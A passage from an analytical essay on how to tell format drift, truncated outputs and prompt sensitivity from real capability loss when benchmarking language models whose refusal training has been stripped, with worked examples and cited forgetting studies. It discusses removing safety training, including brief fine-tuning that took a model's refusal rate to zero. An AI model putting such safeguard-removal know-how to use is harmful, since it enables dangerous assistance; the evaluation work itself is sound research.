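Chance could easily explain the gain but not the loss. The original model solved 935 of the test's 1,319 problems, and the worse version solved 687. Even if the two models had answered separate sets of problems, the 95% interval for the fall would run from about 15 to 22 points. Young takes this as evidence of a substantial loss of capability, and suggests that mathematical reasoning may share internal mechanisms with refusal. But ruling out chance does not rule out format drift, because a model that has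 stopped writing the hash signs may leave them out repeatedly. A longer test would only measure the same marking error more precisely.

All the GSM8K scores in that comparison use the strict rule. Young gives no flexible scores and prints none of the failed answers, so the published results can't settle the matter. They do contain some indirect evidence:

- Each prompt included five solved examples, which should have shown the model how to end its answer.
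- The other two stripped versions of Yi-1.5-9B scored within two points of the original. A fault that affected every stripped version is therefore unlikely, although this particular edit may have changed how the model writes its answers.
- The worse version also lost about 1.5 points on each of MMLU and HellaSwag. The software normally scores these tests by comparing probabilities, so it doesn't have to find an answer in the model's text. Both falls are larger than chance would usually produce.

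The edit therefore probably changed more than the layout of the model's answers. But a 1.5-point loss on two other tests is a poor guide to how much of an 18.8-point loss reflects lost capability.

In the 2026 study, Young used the flexible rule for GSM8K, and the largest fall among the 42 main versions was only 4.0 points. The change of rule may not explain the smaller losses, because the models were different too. The losses may also reflect gentler edits, since the limit on KL divergence in the 2026 search would have ruled out the worse version of Yi-1.5-9B.

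Reading the failed answers would be much more informative. The worse version failed 632 problems. If it were still as good at mathematics as the original, and the strict rule had missed few of the original's correct answers, about 248 of those failures should contain the right answer in a form the rule did not recognise. A random sample of 100 failures should then include about 39 such answers. Finding only two or three would be strong evidence of a real loss. Young says the raw benchmark outputs are archived for replication, so this check is possible if the archive includes the full text of each answer.

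### Answers that run out of room

Testers limit the length of each output. A model that writes longer working or repeats itself, as one edited version of GPT-OSS-20B did, reaches the limit more often. This can lower its score even when the answers it finishes are as accurate as before.

Suppose an original model and its stripped version each attempt the same 1,000 problems.

| Result | Original | Stripped |
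|---|---|---|
| Finished and right | 820 | 670 |
| Finished and wrong | 100 | 90 |
| Unfinished | 80 | 240 |
| Accuracy on all problems | 82.0% | 67.0% |
| Accuracy on finished answers | 89.1% | 88.2% |

The stripped model does 15 percentage points worse across all the problems, but only about one point worse among finished answers. This could support a claim that the edit did almost no harm and that the output limit caused the rest of the drop.

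The second comparison, which excludes unfinished problems, may overstate the stripped model's relative accuracy. Hard problems tend to need longer working, so they are more likely to go unfinished. The stripped model left three times as many problems unfinished as the original, so its 88.2% may come from an easier set of problems than the original's 89.1%.

With unlimited room to answer, the stripped model would have scored between 67%, if all 240 unfinished answers had turned out wrong, and 91%, if all had turned out right. The same reasoning puts the original between 82% and 90%. The stripped model could therefore be anywhere from 23 points worse to 9 points better, and these results alone can't narrow that range.

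A fairer comparison uses only the problems that both models finished. Suppose the stripped model also failed to finish 75 of the 80 problems that the original left unfinished. Both then finished 755 problems, the original alone finished another 165, and the stripped model alone finished five. If the original got 120 of its extra 165 right, and the stripped model got two of its extra five right, their scores on the shared problems are

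original: (820 − 120) / 755 = 92.7%

stripped: (670 − 2) / 755 = 88.5%

The gap is now about four points instead of one. The original model's accuracy was only 73% on the 165 problems that it alone finished, which confirms that they were harder than the rest. If it had got 147 of them right (89%), they would have been about as hard as the others, and the gap on the shared problems would have been less than a point.

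Even this comparison omits the problems on which the stripped model may have declined most. The tester can recover much of the missing information by rerunning both models with a higher output limit. Suppose the original now gets 40 more problems right and leaves 20 unfinished, while the stripped model gets 130 more right and leaves 40 unfinished. Their scores are now 86% and 80%, so the gap has shrunk from 15 points to six. Depending on how many of the unfinished answers would have been right, the original would score between 86% and 88% and the stripped model between 80% and 84%. The loss on this set of problems is therefore between two and eight points, which means the output limit caused part of the 15-point gap but not all of it.

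### Separating the two explanations

Testers can use several checks to tell format drift from capability loss. The table shows the result to expect from each check under each explanation. Real models may show some of both.

| Check | Format drift | Capability loss |
|---|---|---|
| Read the failed outputs | Many contain right answers that the program missed | Most contain real mistakes |
| Mark the same outputs with a flexible rule | Most of the gap closes | Most of the gap remains |
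| Add worked examples that show the layout | The stripped model gains more than the original | Both gain about the same |
| Raise the output limit | Many unfinished answers end correctly | They end wrongly or never end |
| Try several neutral wordings | The gap changes a lot with the wording | The gap is similar under every wording |

The most useful outputs to read are from problems that the original model got right and the stripped model got wrong. The reader should also see some of the original's failures, without knowing which model wrote each answer, because someone looking for format errors in one model may judge it too generously. It also helps to separate cut-off answers that had nearly reached the right result, which suggest that the length limit was too low, from those that had repeated the same line 40 times, which suggest a real fault.

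Rescoring takes almost no work if the tester has saved the outputs. The tester needs to check the new rule against a sample marked by a person, because a looser rule can accept wrong answers. The tester must then score both models under the same rule, because comparing the stripped model's flexible score with the original's published strict score would hide part of any loss.

Worked examples show a model how to present its final answer, but they may also teach it how to solve the problem. Very easy examples, such as adding two and three, reduce that risk because they demonstrate little besides the layout. If only the model without safety training improves when given these examples, that would suggest format drift. If it doesn't improve, the cause remains unclear, because removing the safety training may have made the model worse at copying a layout from examples.

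Raising the limit on answer length is a weaker check for very long answers, since any limit will cut off a model that repeats itself endlessly. The tester can record the share of answers that finish at each of several limits. If that share levels off well below 100%, raising the limit further is unlikely to help. The higher limit should also apply to the original model, which may have unfinished answers that would be correct if completed.

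Neutral wordings, such as "Solve this problem" and "Work out the answer and put the final number on the last line", set the same task without adding hints. Suppose the original model scores between 80% and 83% across five such wordings. If the stripped model's scores range from 62% to 81%, it can still solve most of the problems but has become sensitive to the wording. If its scores all fall between 65% and 68%, the prompt is unlikely to explain the drop.

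The tester then has to decide which score to report. Zhu and colleagues kept each model's best result from ten prompts. This helps show what a model can do, but luck can inflate the score, especially if the model's results vary a lot. Testers can avoid most of that bias by choosing the best wording on half the problems and measuring accuracy on the other half. The average over all wordings is still worth publishing, because ordinary users will not test several prompts before asking a question.

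### Knowledge that prompts do not bring out

A stripped model may fail all of these checks and still have the knowledge in its weights. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies this possibility in models that learn one task after another. The paper defines "spurious forgetting" as a fall in performance because the model no longer applies knowledge it still has to the task.

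Their most controlled experiment used facts about invented people, which the model could not have learned elsewhere. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 people, including their birthdays, universities and employers, and then taught it to answer questions about them. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

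To check whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained copies of it from different stages on questions about half of the first group, then tested them on the other half. The retraining could restore the model's ability to answer this kind of question, but it didn't include the facts in the test. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for a copy from the end of the second task. These scores were also measured more strictly than the earlier low ones, because the whole answer had to match rather than only the first token.

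They found the same pattern, though less clearly, when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight ordinary tasks in sequence. The table gives the model's scores, in per cent, on three of those tasks.

| Task tested | After learning that task | After task 5 | After task 6 | After task 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions in Chinese posts (task 1) | 56.6 | 0.0 | 41.8 | 45.9 |
| Tone of financial statements (task 2) | 71.3 | 0.0 | 62.4 | 56.4 |
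| School science questions (task 5) | 59.3 | 59.3 | 24.5 | 23.9 |

Two scores dropped to zero after training on science questions and rose again after training on arithmetic. Arithmetic could hardly have retaught the model to judge the tone of a financial statement, which suggests that it had kept the ability but was answering in the wrong format. A score of exactly zero also suggests this, since a model choosing at random among a few labels would get some right. But the science score also fell suddenly, by more than half, and did not recover.

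Zheng and colleagues also found that brief further training reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of refusing harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and that training it on ten examples of refusals then raised the rate to about 99%. They treat this as another case of spurious forgetting. It is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because ten examples might teach a model to refuse even if its earlier safety training had not survived. They did not measure whether other abilities disappeared and came back along with refusal.

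A later study shows that a model can have both hidden and lost knowledge. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of invented facts and then on new facts that overlapped with only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly returned as training continued on the new facts alone, and then slowly declined. The model never saw the old facts again, so the part that returned must have survived the collapse.

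They explain the pattern with a simplified memory in which each question leads to an internal state, and that state leads to an answer. Training on the new facts first moves all the old states in the same direction, towards the kinds of answer the new facts require. The new answers replace the old ones, but the old states keep their positions relative to each other. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift shrinks and old answers reappear. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts build up and cause a loss that doesn't reverse.

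When recall in the simplified memory was at its lowest, the correct answer for most of the old facts still ranked first among answers of the right kind. A multiple-choice test that offered only those answers would have shown most of the facts intact, even though free recall had collapsed. Palit and colleagues also restored old facts in a pretrained language model by removing a single direction from each change to its weights. They warn that one accuracy measurement can't show whether knowledge is hidden or gone, and cite earlier work in which a different prompt restored a lost ability.

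None of these experiments removed refusal and then tested whether lost knowledge or reasoning could return. They make hidden knowledge a plausible explanation for a stripped model's loss, but don't show how often it is correct. A tester could adapt the method by briefly training the original and stripped models on the same half of a set of questions and testing both on the other half. If the stripped model caught up, much of the ability was probably still there. The questions would need to cover separate facts, as those about invented people did, because practice on half of a mathematics test could improve the skill itself.

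Brief training also changes the weights, so the recovered score belongs to a new model. If a user downloads the stripped model and can't get the answer with any reasonable prompt, that is still a capability loss in the strict sense, even if someone else could restore the ability.

### When a format failure still matters

Format drift can also cause problems for users when the answers are correct. A person reading the solution to the pen problem will not care whether hash signs come before the 66, but a program that reads thousands of solutions may rely on them and miss every answer without them. If the prompt clearly asked for the hash signs, a model that omits them has also failed to follow an instruction, but if the prompt did not ask for them, the test is at fault.

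Requests to software tools have to follow a fixed form, and small failure rates add up over many requests. If one faulty request ruins a task that needs 20, a model that gets the form right 99.5% of the time will complete about 90% of tasks, and one that gets it right 98% of the time will complete about 67%. Software that detects faulty requests and prompts the model to retry can prevent much of this loss, so the fair test for a user is one of the whole system, including retries.

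Unfinished answers matter even if the model would get them right with a higher token limit. If removing safety training makes a model use three times as many tokens to reach the same answer, the model takes longer and costs more to run, and it may not work in a product with a fixed limit. Reporting accuracy at two or three limits, along with average answer length, lets users judge how much this matters for them.

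A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights should count these format failures much less heavily. Someone seeking dangerous help from a model stripped of its safety training can read an answer in any layout, allow a longer response or correct the chat template. The developer should also count knowledge that returns after brief training as retained, because anyone with the weights can do that training.
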